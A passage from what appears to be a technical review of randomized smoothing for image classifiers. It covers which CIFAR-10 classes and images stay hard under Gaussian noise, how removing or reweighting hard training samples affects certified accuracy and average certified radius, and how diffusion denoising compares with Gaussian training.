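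The conclusion would follow if the images had the same order of difficulty for both networks. The 640 lost images would then be those with a p_A between 0.5 and about 0.61 under Gaussian training. Images between about 0.61 and 0.72 would still be classified correctly but with a smaller radius, and images above 0.72 would gain radius. This is a reasonable guess, since a small drop is enough to take an image near 0.5 below it. But if different images are difficult for the two networks, some that were hard for the Gaussian network will have improved.

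A paired comparison would settle this by comparing each image's results on the two networks. The basic version needs four counts: images certified by both networks, by neither, by only the first and by only the second. These counts also give D, and so the correct standard error for the ImageNet differences. CERTIFY already returns a label and a radius for every image, so anyone with both sets of results can produce the counts without running the networks again. Tracking images below 0.5 also requires recording how often the correct label appeared, which CERTIFY doesn't return.

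Sun and colleagues do not report a paired comparison, although they have released their code and models. A good comparison would need a second Gaussian network as a control, because two Gaussian networks trained from different random starting points also disagree about some images. The second network would misclassify some images that the first barely gets right, so only losses beyond that level would count against CAT-RS.

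The hard images also need a definition that doesn't depend on either network being compared. If "hard" means a p_A below 0.5 for the network being tested, every network has zero accuracy on its own hard images. Averaging p_A over several separately trained Gaussian networks would give one fixed list of hard images for scoring every method.

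## Which images and classes are hard under noise?

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under Gaussian noise is lowest for cats. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) used Gaussian training at seven noise levels and measured the smoothed classifier's accuracy for each class. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67.8% for cats, the worst class, and 93.4% for the best class. At σ = 1.0, cats were still the worst class at 20.8%, and the best class was at 72.8%.

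An image can be hard because noise hides the features that identify its class, because the network's region for that class is small or narrow, or because its label was doubtful even before noise was added.

### Class accuracy at higher noise levels

These are the averages that Mohapatra and colleagues report for six of the noise levels:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | ACR | Mean radius of correctly classified images |
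|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The mean radius of correctly classified images is a poor measure of progress. It rises with σ partly because the radius is proportional to σ, and in units of σ the mean falls from 2.8 to 0.6. The mean also excludes hard images once the classifier gets them wrong. Dividing the ACR by the mean radius gives the share of images classified correctly, which is 82% at σ = 0.12, 47% at 1.0 and 18% at 3.0.

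The ACR counts the lost images as zeros, but it barely changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, even though accuracy on the worst class halves.

Some of the widening gap between classes comes from measuring it in percentage points. If noise weakens the evidence for every class equally, a class at 93% accuracy loses fewer points than a class at 68%. After converting the accuracies with Φ⁻¹ to correct for this, the gap is 1.04 at σ = 0.12, 1.10 at 0.5 and 1.42 at 1.0, so the worst class falls clearly further behind only above σ = 0.5.

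### Why smoothing shrinks enclosed regions

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the shape of the decision regions, the parts of image space that the network assigns to each class. In the simplest case, an image has a single value x. The base classifier might return class A when x is between −1 and 1, and class B everywhere else.

At the edge, x = 1, half of the noisy copies land above 1 and a few more land below −1, and all of these get label B. Class A therefore has less than half the votes, and the smoothed classifier returns B. Smoothing has made the region for A narrower. At the centre, x = 0, A's share of the votes is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, which falls to one half at σ = 1.48. Above that noise level, the smoothed classifier never returns A.

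| σ | Votes for A at the centre | Smoothed region for A | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | −0.93 to 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | −0.74 to 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | −0.48 to 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

The region disappears at a smaller σ in higher dimensions. A disc of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.85, and Mohapatra and colleagues calculate 0.651 for a ball of the same radius in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty. In high dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies land at a distance from the image of about σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a ball-shaped region needs a radius of about 55σ to avoid disappearing.

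A region that extends to infinity can also shrink if it is narrow. At the tip of a 60-degree wedge in two dimensions, only a sixth of the noisy copies fall inside it. Smoothing moves the tip back by a distance proportional to σ, but the wedge never disappears. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) trained a network on two-dimensional data in which one class filled a narrow sector. With σ = 0.6 everywhere, the smoothed classifier misclassified points near the sector's boundary, and using less noise there corrected some of these errors.

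Gaussian training offsets much of the shrinking because the network learns to label noisy copies correctly, which enlarges its regions. Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, the network gave almost every noisy image the same label, so accuracy was 98% on the best class and 0% on more than three quarters of the classes.

The theory shows how a class can vanish, but this may not be what happens to cats. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a class loses all of its certifiable region by σ = 0.71 if the region fits inside the smallest ball containing all possible images. But networks trained with Gaussian noise certify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0, so their regions must extend well beyond that ball. Nobody appears to have measured the shape of the cat region in such a network.

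Too little training on noise may also explain part of the gap. Training on 10 noisy copies of each image instead of 1 raised accuracy on the worst class from 67% to 76% at σ = 0.12 and from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.0. But with 50 copies, it fell to 0% at σ = 0.5 and 3% at σ = 1.0. Mohapatra and colleagues think this shows a fundamental problem with training on noise. It seems more likely that the optimisation failed, because extra copies make the estimate of the training loss more precise without changing its expected value.

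### Lost evidence and doubtful labels

Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes if the same image can belong to more than one class, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind.

They prove that blurring the data cannot reduce the Bayes error. At each point, the best classifier picks the class with the highest probability density. Blurring replaces each class's density with an average over nearby points, and the highest of these averages cannot exceed the average of the highest densities. The proof covers any noise distribution, including Gaussian, but their experiments use uniform blurring. The Bayes error rose from 8.5% to 9.2% on one synthetic dataset and from 5.4% to 9.7% on another.

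Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 if an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 2/255. The best method they cite, from 2023, reached 62.84%. Smoothed classifiers are also below this limit. An L2 radius of 0.43 covers all such changes, and CAT-RS with σ = 0.25 certifies about 61% of images at that radius (interpolated). The limit is only a rough guide because it depends on estimating probability densities in 3,072 dimensions from a limited set of images.

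*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement that allows a small share of the perturbed images to be misclassified. The Bayes error still sets a limit, but it is the limit for a much smaller range of perturbations.

In smoothing, the mean p_A is limited by the Bayes error on noisy images, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on them. If that error is 30%, the mean p_A is at most 0.7. Then at most 72% of images can have a p_A of 0.977 or more, which a radius of 2σ requires. But every image could still have a p_A of 0.7 and be classified correctly. The information lost to noise therefore limits large radii much more than accuracy at radius zero. An image is misclassified only if the network assigns its noisy copies to some other class more often than to the correct one.

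Doubtful labels probably explain only a minority of hard images. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of unblurred images at 3% to 5% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, while even the stronger Gaussian baseline fails to certify 19% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25. Some researchers argue that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would make the Bayes error small. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information and that annotators disagreed about the label of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. That disagreement may be slight, though, so it does not mean that a third of the labels are doubtful.

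If a test image has the wrong label, better training cannot make it easier. A network that recognises the true class gets a radius of zero, and the better it recognises that class, the lower its p_A.

A network can learn a wrong label for a training image without becoming robust on that image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* gave false labels to 1% of the training images, chosen because they were close to a decision boundary, and used adversarial training without smoothing. For 91% of the false labels the network had learned, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 restored the original label. Ordinary attacks of the same size succeeded on 37% of correctly classified images. Choosing images close to a decision boundary exaggerates this difference.

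### Noise level or training method?

Mohapatra and colleagues varied the noise level and used Gaussian training throughout, so their figures don't show how the methods that raise ACR affect individual classes. The closest evidence is in Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, who report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Gaussian training and SmoothAdv at the same noise levels. Four of their comparisons are:

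| σ | Radius | Gaussian, all classes | Gaussian, worst class | SmoothAdv, all classes | SmoothAdv, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 26% | 69.0% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 32% | 63.4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.6% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

SmoothAdv has higher overall accuracy than Gaussian training in eight of the study's nine such comparisons where certification is possible. Its worst-class accuracy is higher in three of the nine, lower in three and equal in three. The overall gains therefore seem mostly not to extend to the weakest class. It is less clear that SmoothAdv harms that class, because Jin and colleagues tested only 50 images per class. The 10-point drop at σ = 0.5 is a difference of five images, with a standard error of about 9 points.

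There appear to be no published per-class accuracies for MACER, Consistency, SmoothMix or CAT-RS. Grouping the existing certification results by class would give them, without any new certification.

Cats are also the weakest class for many networks that don't use smoothing. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated an average certified robustness score for each class in 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the networks, and cars had the highest in 10. Gaussian noise therefore cannot be the only reason cats are hard. Networks with higher overall scores also tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, but this gap is an absolute difference, so it would double if every class's score doubled.

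Some of the disadvantage is avoidable. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with an extra penalty, using these steps in each pass through the data:

1. Smooth the current network and record how often it mistakes each class for each other class.
2. Calculate which of these confusions contribute most to the largest singular value of the table of errors. This value is closely tied to the error rate of the worst class.
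3. Give images involved in those confusions more weight in the loss.

Starting from the Gaussian-trained networks, this raised the worst class's certified accuracy by 2 to 10 points in all nine combinations of noise level and radius. Overall accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.2 points. Each gain amounts to only one to five images, but their consistency suggests the weakest class can improve with little loss of accuracy in the others.

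### When the losses fall on one group

A classifier may be least robust on photographs of people of a particular race or gender. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compares groups by the share of their correctly classified images that are further than a given distance from a decision boundary. They estimated these distances with both attacks and randomised smoothing. In almost all the cases they studied, including two datasets of faces, some groups were less robust than others.

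One of their examples is a network that predicts a person's age group. A perturbation of L2 size 0.5 changed the prediction for a Black woman, while the prediction for a white man withstood a perturbation of the same size. (Nanda and colleagues add that predicting age from faces is itself a flawed task.)

The ACR can rise even when a model gets much worse on one group. For example, a face recognition system with σ = 0.5 might be tested on 900 images from one group and 100 from another. At first every image has a p_A of 0.9, so the ACR is 0.64. Retraining then raises p_A to 0.95 in the larger group and lowers it to 0.45 in the smaller one. The ACR rises to 0.74 and accuracy is still 90%, but the system now fails on every image from the smaller group.

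If the same 100 failures had been spread evenly, with 90 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, the ACR, the certified accuracy at every radius and the whole distribution of p_A would have been the same. None of these measures shows how the failures are divided between the groups unless researchers report it separately for each group.

The same uncertainty applies to CAT-RS, which produces 640 fewer correct certificates than Gaussian training at σ = 0.5. If the loss were spread evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each class would lose 6.4 percentage points. If half of it fell on a single class, that class would lose 32 points, and the published totals would be the same.

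## What happens when hard training samples are removed or given less weight?

Removing hard images from the training set raises the ACR and, at low noise levels, barely lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues found this while testing whether a network can reach a high ACR by favouring easy images. They made three changes to Gaussian training, which together gave a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 than any method they compared it with, but lowered accuracy at radius zero by 4.7 to 9.5 percentage points. When they tested the changes separately, most of that loss came from an adversarial search for difficult noise, not from removing hard images.

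### Three changes to Gaussian training

Training lasts 150 passes through the data. The first 60 or 70 passes are ordinary Gaussian training with four noisy copies per image. After this warm-up, three changes start at the same time.

1. Removal: run the network on 100 noisy copies of each training image, and permanently drop every image whose estimated p_A is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at the two higher noise levels.
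2. Reweighting: every ten passes, estimate the radius of each remaining image from 16 noisy copies, and draw images with a larger radius more often.
3. Noise search: for each noisy copy that the network labels correctly, change the noise in small steps, keeping its length fixed, until the network mislabels the copy or the steps run out.

Each pass still draws as many images as the full training set contains, so removal doesn't shorten training.

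The sampling weight of an image is

w = max(1, Φ⁻¹(p̂) / Φ⁻¹(0.75)),

where p̂ is the lower confidence bound on p_A from the 16 copies, with a failure probability of 0.1. Only three weights are possible:

| Correct copies out of 16 | p̂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 0.70 or less | 1 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 1.64 |

Training therefore draws an easy image at most about 1.6 times as often as a hard one. This favours easy images much less than ACR does. An image with p_A = 0.99 has an average weight of 1.56, while its radius rises 15 times as steeply with p_A as the radius of an image just above 0.5. Sixteen copies are also too few to distinguish an image at 0.99 from one at 0.9999, because the network usually labels all of them correctly in both cases.

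The noise search keeps the length of each noise sample fixed because the Gaussian density depends only on length, so each altered sample is as likely as the original. But the search makes samples that fool the network far more common than they are under Gaussian noise, so the network no longer trains on the noise distribution used for certification.

At σ = 0.5, the search takes up to six steps of length 0.25, so it can move the noise by about 1.5, or 3σ. If the decision boundary is flat, a perfect search that far would raise the share of mislabelled copies from 50% to 99.9% for an image with p_A = 0.5, and from 0.1% to 46% for an image with p_A = 0.999. Like the attacks in SmoothAdv and CAT-RS, the search mainly gives the network more errors to learn from on easy images.

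### A high ACR with up to 42% of the images gone

The full method has these results on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Training images dropped | ACR | ACR of CAT-RS | Accuracy at radius 0 | Gaussian training at radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.564 | 0.562 | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.760 | 0.757 | 59.3% | 68.7% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.844 | 0.815 | 42.0% | 51.5% |

The method clearly outperforms CAT-RS only at σ = 1.0. Over three training runs, its mean ACR was 0.561 (standard deviation 0.002) at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 (standard deviation 0.001) at σ = 0.5.

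On ImageNet, the method's ACR gain over Gaussian training was 85% to 97% of the best existing method's gain. Sun and colleagues left out reweighting there to save time. They removed hard images from the start of training, using a network already trained with Gaussian noise to find them, and used a much lower p_A threshold of 0.2 or 0.1. The ImageNet result therefore comes from the noise search and the removal of only the hardest images.

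A network can thus reach a very high ACR without training on two fifths of the training images after the warm-up. This doesn't show that ignoring hard images is enough to produce that ACR, because the noise search is a form of adversarial training and also applies to any copy of a hard image that the network labels correctly.

### Which change costs the accuracy?

Sun and colleagues also trained networks with every combination of the three changes. Each cell gives certified accuracy at radius zero, followed by the ACR.

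| Changes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian training) | 81.3% (0.486) | 68.7% (0.562) | 51.5% (0.534) |
| Removal | 81.2% (0.515) | 68.4% (0.627) | 46.8% (0.665) |
| Reweighting | 81.3% (0.512) | 68.1% (0.662) | 49.9% (0.695) |
| Noise search | 76.7% (0.537) | 63.4% (0.701) | 47.3% (0.690) |
| Removal, reweighting | 81.1% (0.523) | 68.5% (0.672) | 48.8% (0.736) |
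| Removal, noise search | 77.4% (0.550) | 63.4% (0.731) | 47.0% (0.771) |
| Reweighting, noise search | 75.0% (0.554) | 56.1% (0.741) | 39.7% (0.818) |
| All three | 76.6% (0.564) | 59.3% (0.760) | 42.0% (0.844) |

The published comparison at σ = 0.5 uses the weaker one-copy Gaussian baseline, and removing hard samples seems to add 2.7 points over it. Compared with the four-copy baseline in the table above, removing them loses 0.3 points.

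At σ = 0.25, removal alone leaves accuracy at radius zero almost unchanged and raises it at every larger reported radius: from 66.7% to 69.3% at 0.25, from 50.0% to 53.7% at 0.5 and from 32.4% to 36.8% at 0.75. The same happens at σ = 0.5, where accuracy at radius 1.0 rises from 23.7% to 29.0%. But at σ = 1.0, removal lowers accuracy by 4.7 points at radius zero and 2.0 points at radius 0.25, and starts to raise it only somewhere between radius 0.25 and 0.5.

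Removal and reweighting together give 47%, 56% and 65% of the full method's ACR gain at the three noise levels, from lowest to highest. They lower accuracy at radius zero by only 0.2, 0.2 and 2.7 points. At σ = 0.5, this combination has nearly the same ACR as MACER (0.672 against 0.680), and its accuracy at radius zero is 3.8 points higher. Shifting the emphasis of training from hard images to easy ones therefore does not, by itself, have to reduce accuracy much.

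The noise search alone causes a drop of 4 to 5 points at every noise level, and the drop is much larger when the search is combined with reweighting. At σ = 0.5, the drop is 0.6 points with reweighting alone, 5.3 with the search alone, and 12.6 with both. Reweighting draws easy images more often, and the search then turns many of their noisy copies into errors, so each probably amplifies the other's effect.

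Adding removal to those two changes raises accuracy at radius zero by 1.6, 3.2 and 2.3 points, even though the network trains on fewer hard images. At σ = 0.5, the improvement shrinks from 3.2 points at radius zero to 0.3 at radius 1.0 and disappears at larger radii. The test images that benefit are therefore mostly ones with a small radius, although removal is meant to favour easy images.

### Why removal can help hard test images

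The network may never learn a training image with a very low p_A. Under Gaussian training, such images still have large gradients. Dropping them gives more influence on training to images the network can learn, including some it barely gets right.

Removal also gives the remaining images extra training, because the number of draws per pass stays the same. With 9%, 20% and 42% of the images gone, each remaining image appears 1.10, 1.25 and 1.72 times as often on average. An image just above the threshold therefore gets more training than in ordinary Gaussian training. Researchers could separate this effect from that of losing the hard images by shortening each pass in proportion to the number of images dropped.

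The worse result at σ = 1.0 suggests that some of the 42% of training images dropped at that noise level were still useful. The network may have been gradually learning them, or they may have helped it recognise similar test images. Extra training on the remaining images did not make up for removing them.

At this noise level, adding reweighting to removal raises accuracy at radius zero from 46.8% to 48.8%. This result is harder to explain, because reweighting favours easy images and lowers accuracy when used alone. Each combination seems to have been trained only once, but the full method's accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points between runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

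### The last gains in ACR cost the most

Sun and colleagues varied the number and length of the steps in the noise search at σ = 0.5. The trade-off is easiest to see when the results are in order of the furthest distance that the search can move the noise:

| Steps | Furthest distance | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0.672 | 68.5% | 32.4% | 9.3% |
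| 2 of length 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.719 | 66.2% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| 6 of length 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.744 | 64.2% | 38.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 of length 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.752 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 19.7% |
| 6 of length 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 38.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 of length 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.748 | 57.0% | 38.7% | 23.6% |
| 10 of length 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.732 | 54.1% | 37.8% | 24.6% |

Going from no search to a distance of 0.5 lowers accuracy at radius zero by about half a point for each 0.01 gained in ACR. Between distances of 1.0 and 1.5, accuracy at radius zero falls by 3.4 points for the same gain. Beyond 1.5, ACR and accuracy at radius zero both fall.

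Halving the step length from the setting with the highest ACR would lower the ACR by 2% and restore 4.9 points of accuracy. The version with two steps has higher certified accuracy than MACER and SmoothAdv at all eight radii compared, and at radius zero it is only 2.5 points below Gaussian training. Anyone choosing settings by ACR would reject both versions. With four steps, certified accuracy is within one point of CAT-RS at every radius, which suggests that CAT-RS makes nearly the same trade-off.

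The length of the warm-up also affects ACR and accuracy. Starting the changes at pass 130 instead of pass 70 lowers the ACR from 0.760 to 0.738 and raises accuracy at radius zero from 59.3% to 61.4%. Twenty passes of the new training after 130 of Gaussian training are therefore enough to match the ACR of SmoothMix. Starting at pass 50 lowers both the ACR (to 0.738) and accuracy at radius zero (to 58.0%).

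Sun and colleagues explain these results by the timing of removal. If images are removed too early, the network loses some that it would soon have learned, while late removal means it spends less of its training on easy images. But their algorithm starts reweighting and the noise search at the same pass as removal, so any of the three could be why timing matters. The noise search seems a likely reason because it has the largest effect on accuracy in the other tests.

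The threshold for dropping images has much less effect. Across the values Sun and colleagues tried at σ = 0.5, the ACR ranged from 0.740 to 0.760 and accuracy at radius zero stayed between 59.2% and 60.0%.

### Self-paced weights in SPACTE

Dropping an image is irreversible, even if the network could have learned it later. *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) instead weights images, and a weight that has been lowered can rise again. Its method, SPACTE, adapts self-paced learning, in which a network concentrates on easy examples first and gradually takes on harder ones.

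SPACTE uses a single network that splits into five branches, called heads, for the last third of its layers. Each head scores the labels separately, and the network averages the scores. A penalty keeps the heads' weights different from one another. This brings some of the benefit of an ensemble at a lower cost. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 30 seconds, compared with 91 for five separate networks and 17 for one. In each training step, SPACTE does the following:

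1. Run every head on two noisy copies of each image and average the cross-entropy losses. Fang and colleagues call this average, L, the smoothed loss.
2. Give the image a weight of 1 if L is at most a threshold λ, and a weight of (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 + e^(L−λ)) otherwise.
3. Pass each head's weights to the next head, which uses them in its own loss. The last head passes its weights to the first.

The threshold λ starts at the logarithm of the number of classes (2.30 for CIFAR-10), which is the loss of a network that gives every label the same probability. During training, λ moves along a logarithmic curve to a final value that the user chooses.

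At the initial threshold, the weight drops from 1 to 0.55 as soon as the loss exceeds λ. It falls to 0.17 at a loss of 4, where the correct label has a probability of about 2%, and to 0.03 at a loss of 6. An image's weight never reaches zero, and it rises again if the network starts to learn the image.

Fang and colleagues compared five-head networks with and without this weighting, using three different losses in the heads. Each cell gives the change in certified accuracy at radius zero, in percentage points, followed by the change in ACR.

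| Loss in each head | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | +2.6 (+0.029) | +1.8 (+0.039) | +1.2 (+0.066) |
| Consistency | −2.8 (+0.007) | −1.6 (+0.001) | −1.0 (+0.056) |
| SmoothMix | −2.2 (+0.001) | −5.6 (+0.009) | −5.6 (+0.011) |

The ACR rises in all nine comparisons, but accuracy at radius zero rises only with Gaussian training, where the weights raise certified accuracy at every radius reported. With SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, the weights lower accuracy at radius zero by 5.6 points and raise the ACR by about 1%. The test set had only 500 images, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the direction of change is the same at all three noise levels for each loss.

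The gains with Gaussian training agree with what Sun and colleagues found when they removed and reweighted training samples without the noise search. Gaussian training gives hard images a large influence, and reducing that influence seems to do little harm. Consistency and SmoothMix already give easy images more relative influence, so giving those images still more weight may overemphasise them.

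The two studies report different results when training includes an attack. Removing hard images raised accuracy at radius zero in Sun and colleagues' full method, but giving them less weight lowered it with SmoothMix. These results are only loosely comparable because SPACTE also passes its image weights between heads, which makes the heads differ more. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving hard images less weight.

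### Hard images in adversarial training

Researchers have also studied hard images in adversarial training without smoothing, where they measure a network's accuracy on attacked images instead of certifying its robustness. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They ranked the training images by how often the network got them wrong during training, then dropped either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000.

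| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Dropping the hardest fifth raises accuracy under attack by 1.6 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. When Sun and colleagues also dropped a fifth of the images, at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell by 0.3 points at radius zero and rose by more than 5 points at radii of 0.75 and 1.0. A network can learn faint patterns from hard images that help on clean images but are easy for an attacker to change. Certified accuracy at radius zero already requires correct labels under heavy noise, which probably hides many of those patterns, and this may be why it fell less than clean accuracy.

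Lee and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks memorise the hardest images instead of learning anything general from them. The network's accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images was almost 100% when training included them and 0% when it did not. Accuracy on the easiest images did not fall to zero when they were left out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues chose the hardest images on the basis that networks kept getting them wrong.

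A test with random labels supports them better. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels lowered accuracy on clean images but barely changed accuracy under attack, so the correct labels for those images had added almost nothing to robustness.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof, using a simple model with two labels. Ordinary images have one strong feature that an attacker cannot reverse and many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Hard images lack the strong feature but have one that looks strong in training and is weak on new images. With m ordinary and n hard images, adversarial training gives the strong feature a weight proportional to m/(m + n) and the misleading one a weight proportional to n/(m + n). They conclude that adding hard images always lowers accuracy under attack.

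The proof adds little to the experiments. It assumes that hard images contain nothing robust to learn. Also, in the published formulas, accuracy depends on n only if the classifier has a non-zero bias, a constant that favours one label. The two labels in this model are equally common and mirror each other, so the natural bias is zero, and adding hard images then doesn't change accuracy on ordinary images.

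In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by average loss and tracked the groups during training. The network fitted the easiest groups first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell quickly while errors on attacked test images increased. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

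But Liu and colleagues also found that adding harder images to the easiest ones improved robustness, as long as training stopped early. This fits the smoothing result at σ = 1.0, where dropping 42% of the images removed some that were still useful.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving hard images less weight, by multiplying each image's loss by a weight proportional to the probability that the network gave its correct label under attack. Compared with a fast version of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 44.5% to 46.2%. Replacing part of the true label with a running average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.2%. Training the network towards less certain answers on hard images may therefore work better than reducing their weight. Lee and colleagues propose a similar method, which spreads part of the target probability over the other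 labels, with a larger part for harder images.

### Giving hard images more weight

The opposite approach, giving hard samples more weight, has a poor record in adversarial training. Liu and colleagues discuss geometry-aware reweighting, which gives more weight to images on which an attack succeeds in fewer steps. Other researchers later broke this defence with attacks designed for it. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that networks should avoid fitting hard images, but this is only one method, and its weakness may have had other causes.

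That failure is also weak evidence about smoothing. An attack tailored to a smoothed classifier cannot overturn a valid certificate, so giving hard images extra weight could not make the classifier falsely appear robust in the same way. If the extra weight didn't help, that would be visible in the certified accuracy.

Which images get extra weight would probably matter more than how much they get. A rule based on loss alone gives the most weight to images with wrong labels and to images that noise has made unrecognisable. An image with a p_A of 0.45 is a better candidate for extra weight, because a small improvement would make its prediction correct. At σ = 0.5 and 1.0, Sun and colleagues' removal step keeps images with an estimated p_A between 0.4 and 0.5, so it gives some of these images extra training by accident.

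Another option is to favour images involved in the confusions that most harm the weakest class. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this helped that class and barely reduced overall accuracy.

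## Can one model do well at both small and large radii?

One model can do well at both to some extent. Better base classifiers can raise certified accuracy at small and large radii together. Choosing a separate noise level for each image has helped less, because the choice must also withstand an attack.

### Noise level and training

Using the same noise level σ for every image creates one trade-off, because a small σ limits the certified radius and a large σ makes many images unrecognisable. Training creates another, even at a fixed σ. For example, CAT-RS certifies more CIFAR-10 images than Gaussian training at large radii but fewer at radius zero.

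Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, separate two kinds of error by how the classifier votes on noisy copies of an image. If no label wins more than half of the votes, they call the error over-smoothing and attribute it to the noise level. If a wrong label wins more than half, they call it over-confidence and attribute it to the network's biases. For one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, 43.8% of the test images had over-smoothing errors and 7.6% had over-confidence errors. Less noise could therefore correct many of the errors at that noise level, although scattered votes can also come from poor training.

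Some conflict between images is unavoidable, because the certified radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Otherwise, a point could lie inside both regions and need two labels. For a single image, a large radius requires either a lot of noise or a p_A very close to 1. A radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.25 needs a p_A of about 1 − 10⁻⁹, and certifying it would take about 7 billion noisy copies of the image.

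But different images could use different noise levels. The loss from training also seems partly avoidable, since Sun and colleagues raised the ACR at σ = 0.5 by removing and reweighting training images, with almost no drop in accuracy at radius zero.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Gaussian training asks one network both to cope with noise and to recognise the image. Diffusion-denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the first job to a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. For each noisy copy, it works as follows:

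1. Find the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, and rescale the copy to fit.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise, and subtract the estimate in a single step.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The usual guarantee still holds, because the theorem allows any base classifier and the two networks together count as one. Jeong and Shin compared this method with Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, using the same classifier architecture and N = 10,000:

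| σ | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 87.0% | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | Denoised | 89.5% | 59.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 69.9% | 45.9% | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | Denoised | 75.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% | 14.3% |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 42.2% | 27.9% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| 1.0 | Denoised | 48.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | 11.8% |

The denoiser raises accuracy at every radius that σ allows, including radius zero, but it doesn't replace the methods that enlarge radii. At σ = 0.5, the denoised classifier is 13 points ahead of CAT-RS at radius zero and level with it at 0.5, but its accuracy of 14.3% at radius 1.5 is below CAT-RS's 20.6% at the larger radius of 1.75. This comparison is rough because the denoised classifier is larger and pre-trained, while the CAT-RS figures come from ten times as many noisy copies.

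The denoiser also makes mistakes. If ε is the true noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate, the classifier receives the original image plus σ(ε − ε̂). In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) change the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result. On CIFAR-10, their classifier's accuracy was 75.2% at radius zero, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. Fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images gave 72.8%, 48.8% and 42.8%, apparently at the same σ of 0.5.

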